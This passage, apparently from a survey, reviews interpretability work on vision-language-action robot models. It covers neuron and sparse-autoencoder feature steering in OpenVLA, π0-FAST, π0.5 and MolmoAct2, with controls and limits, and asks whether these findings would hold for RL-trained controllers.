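In simulation, activating "fast" units in OpenVLA moved the arm 28% further on average than activating "slow" units. For "up" units, the effect was more than ten times larger in late layers than in early ones. As with the simulated rat, steering worked best in the layers closest to the motor commands, where it provides the least evidence about how the network chooses a movement.

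The researchers also tested a VLA called π0-FAST on a real UR5 arm, after fine-tuning it on demonstrations that varied in height or speed, without labelling the variations. Activating "low" units made the arm carry a toy lower, but "high" units made little difference. In the speed test, the robot carried out only the unsteered actions, while the researchers recorded what the steered model would have done. Activating "slow" units reduced the speed of the recorded actions, while "fast" units had little effect. The test therefore shows that steering changed the model's output, but not that the robot could complete the task slowly.

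Steering randomly chosen units had little effect, and adding a word such as "low" to the prompt had a weaker effect than steering the groups of units. These controls suggest that the groups' meanings mattered. The demonstrations included both low and slow movements, so these behaviours were not emergent.

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*. According to Grant and colleagues, features in π0.5 could steer which object a real robot chose when it had no instruction, but most features were tied to particular recordings or scenes. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* summarises the result as at most one general feature in ten, and fewer than one in 200 in OpenVLA.

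That paper, published in November 2026, argues that the scarcity of general features came from the method. Swann and colleagues had averaged the activity across all positions before training their main autoencoders, and a person had looked at the recordings in which each feature was active and then named it. The newer project trained on each position separately, kept a name only if it also fitted new recordings, and found many general features. In OpenVLA, setting a single feature steered the arm for 12 of 14 kinds of movement. For those 12, the share of time steps with the named movement rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Random features of equal strength did not steer the arm.

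Some quantities, such as a gripper's position in three dimensions, may not fit a single direction. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) therefore gives each feature a block of three numbers. The researchers placed two objects at opposite ends of a table, told a VLA called MolmoAct2 to pick up one, and edited its activity until it predicted a reach towards the other.

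They could do this in an early layer by changing activity linked to the object's name. On new scenes, about two blocks reproduced 84% of the effect of copying in all the activity at that position. Ordinary sparse autoencoders needed three or four features to reproduce 82%. Each block contains three numbers, so the blocks used fewer features but more numbers. The result supports the idea that early layers select an object and later layers turn that choice into a movement, although this test scored only the model's first predicted movements.

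### From imitation to RL

The injection and steering experiments all used VLAs trained mainly by imitation, so their findings may not apply to controllers trained by RL. An imitation-trained model can match its demonstrations without using the instruction, or without tracking an object that is always in the same place. RL would penalise both shortcuts if the objects and goals varied during training, because the robot would fail more often, but it might strengthen them if the scene stayed the same. Häon and colleagues' method for naming units also depends on a vocabulary, which the small RL policies that control walking robots do not have.

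SimpleVLA-RL offers a way to test this, because it fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT, one of the models Grant and colleagues studied. Researchers could compare how the model responds to moved objects and missing instructions before and after RL. They could also look for a direction linked to pushing in the RL-trained model and add it to the imitation-trained one. If the imitation-trained model pushed the can into place, RL would probably have made the model use an existing ability more often instead of creating a new one.
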